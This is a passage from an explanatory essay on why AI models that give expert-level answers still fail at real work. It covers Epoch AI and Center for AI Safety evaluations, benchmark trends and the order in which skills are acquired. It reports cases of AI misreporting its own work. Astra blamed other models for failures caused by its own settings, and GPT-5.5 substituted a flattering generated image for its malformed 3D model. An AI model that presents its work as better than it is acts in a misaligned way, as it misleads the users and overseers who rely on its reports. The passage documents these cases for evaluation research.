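The café owner's problem lies between these extremes. His takings are in a spreadsheet, the rent is in an email and the builder's quote is a scanned page. IBTimes UK describes a test of this step, choosing the right figures from real spreadsheets and reports. OpenAI says GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five attempts. It got at least one attempt wrong on the rest, and an owner who asks only once would not know whether his question was one of these.

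### Checking one's own results

Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, tested models on its staff's regular tasks, such as planning research projects and designing graphics. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria that Epoch applies to its employees. They consider a task fit to automate only if a model meets all the criteria, and they would have rejected or sent back every piece of work if a colleague had submitted it.

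Epoch asked Astra to run a small experiment on other models. Astra set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported the missing answers as a key finding about the models' abilities, whereas a careful researcher would have suspected her own settings first.

Epoch later tested Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models, and none met the standard, according to *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026). The standard is demanding, since a typical adult would presumably fail most of these tasks too.

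The Center for AI Safety found that its agents were also too optimistic about their own work. It improved the results by adding a separate agent that reviews each project as a demanding client would and sends it back for changes. But AI reviewers have limits. GPT-5.5 made a malformed 3D model of a bathroom, then used an image generator to produce an attractive picture in place of a true view of the model. A reviewer would have to open the 3D file to notice. When the researchers tried using an AI judge instead of human evaluators, it passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, compared with 6.25% for the humans. The judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it could track progress but not measure how close any model was to the human standard.

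Mollick, writing in One Useful Thing, found subtler faults in Fable 5.2. He asked it to recreate a famously difficult literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. The first version was accurate but so dull that he told it to start again, and the next resembled a children's game. The model fixed each problem in minutes but had not noticed any of them itself. A research paper it wrote for him grew to 182 pages because it added an analysis in response to every criticism and never cut anything.

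### Dealing with several people

No published test seems to compare AI with humans at handling several people who have different interests. The Remote Labor Index leaves out client contact, and METR gives interaction with other people as one reason its time horizons don't translate into jobs. Mollick's definition of AGI also excludes such interaction, and he stopped his business experiment before the model had to sell anything.

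The persuasion trials offer a little evidence, since the AI in them beat elite debaters, but it was trying to persuade one stranger for 14 minutes. The tenant's solicitor has to keep the trust of a client who wants to stay in her home while making concessions to an opponent who wants her out. The solicitor also has to remember what she has promised each of them.

### Why easy and hard change places

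People infer a great deal about someone's abilities from one good piece of work. If a solicitor writes an excellent letter, her client assumes she can also read a calendar, notice a missing page and remember the case next week. That assumption is usually correct, because human abilities are related and people learn simple skills long before advanced ones.

A rough calculation shows how safe. Suppose legal writing and some simple skill have a correlation of 0.5 among adults, and 99% of adults have the simple skill. On a normal curve, the 1% who lack it are those with a z-score below −2.33. Someone at the 90th percentile for legal writing has a z-score of 1.28 there, so her expected z-score on the simple skill is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64, with a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.5²) = 0.87. The chance that she lacks the skill is:

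Φ((−2.33 − 0.64) ÷ 0.87) ≈ 0.0003

That is about one in 3,000, compared with one in 100 for adults in general. But the correlation was measured in people and may not hold for a model.

Models acquire abilities in a different order from people, probably because they learn from different material. Many people have written explanations of the law, but hardly anyone writes down how they noticed that a file was blank. Developers can also train models most easily on tasks whose results a program can check. This fits what Hong and colleagues saw at Epoch, where the models were better at clearly defined work such as coding and worse at tasks that required judgement or picking up a style from examples. The roboticist Hans Moravec made a similar observation in the 1980s, when computers could play a decent game of draughts but could not match a small child at seeing and moving.

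The Remote Labor Index gives the clearest evidence that the projects people take longer to finish are not necessarily harder for AI. The Center for AI Safety found that success rates stayed flat or rose slightly as human hours increased. In July, models finished in minutes some digital art and coding that would take a person hours, but they could not transcribe music or test a fast-moving game, which are quick jobs for someone with the skill. Human time is a loose guide to what AI can do even within software. METR found that on tasks that take people roughly two hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

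Zvi Mowshowitz complains in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, a newsletter post from November 2026, that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted. This is one writer's impression of a new model, but if he is right, the model lacks a skill that most junior office workers have on their first day.

An expert-level answer about an eviction is evidence that the assistant knows housing law, but only weak evidence that it could run the case. The same answer from a human would be strong evidence that they could run it.

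### Whether the gaps will last

Optimists can point to how fast scores have risen. The best result on the Remote Labor Index has doubled about four times in 13 months. When ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, the best model scored 0.5%. Six months later, Astra scored 62.7% in the standard set-up. In February 2026, Epoch researcher Anson Ho tried to hand his job over to AI, and it failed every task. By October, Epoch had dropped basic chart-making from its tests because Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first try. Epoch had also begun using AI for some of that work.

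Longer projects are succeeding too. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) claims that the new model spent 30 hours turning the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check. It also claims that the model helped engineers with software migrations that would otherwise have been infeasible. These are a company's claims about its own product. Formal proof is also unusually well suited to AI because the checking program reports every mistake, while a solicitor who misreads a client gets no such immediate correction.

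The recent pace can't continue for long on the index. Another doubling would bring the score to about 83%, and there is no room for one after that. Brand and Burnham (2026) review the index, GDPval and a similar test for Epoch in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* They expect progress on these benchmarks to go along with real usefulness, but they don't think high scores would mean that AI could do whole digital professions, because the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained.

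Defining AGI as giving better advice than a typical person on any subject would avoid the problem, because an AI would not have to model a bathroom or manage a case for months. This definition would be coherent but much narrower than any of the main ones, and "general" would refer only to the range of subjects.

Good advice also requires some of the skills that assistants lack. An assistant that forgets the user's ulcer may recommend the wrong painkiller. One that can't find a clause in a 40-page tenancy agreement will give the tenant generic answers, and one that doesn't check its own work may send her to court with a letter that has the wrong date. A solicitor's advice, given over several meetings with the client's papers at hand, is closer to the work in this section than to a single chat reply.

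Typical adults could not do most of the tasks in these tests, but they can hold a job for years, learn from their mistakes in it and get along with colleagues. Researchers have still done very little to compare AI with people on those abilities.
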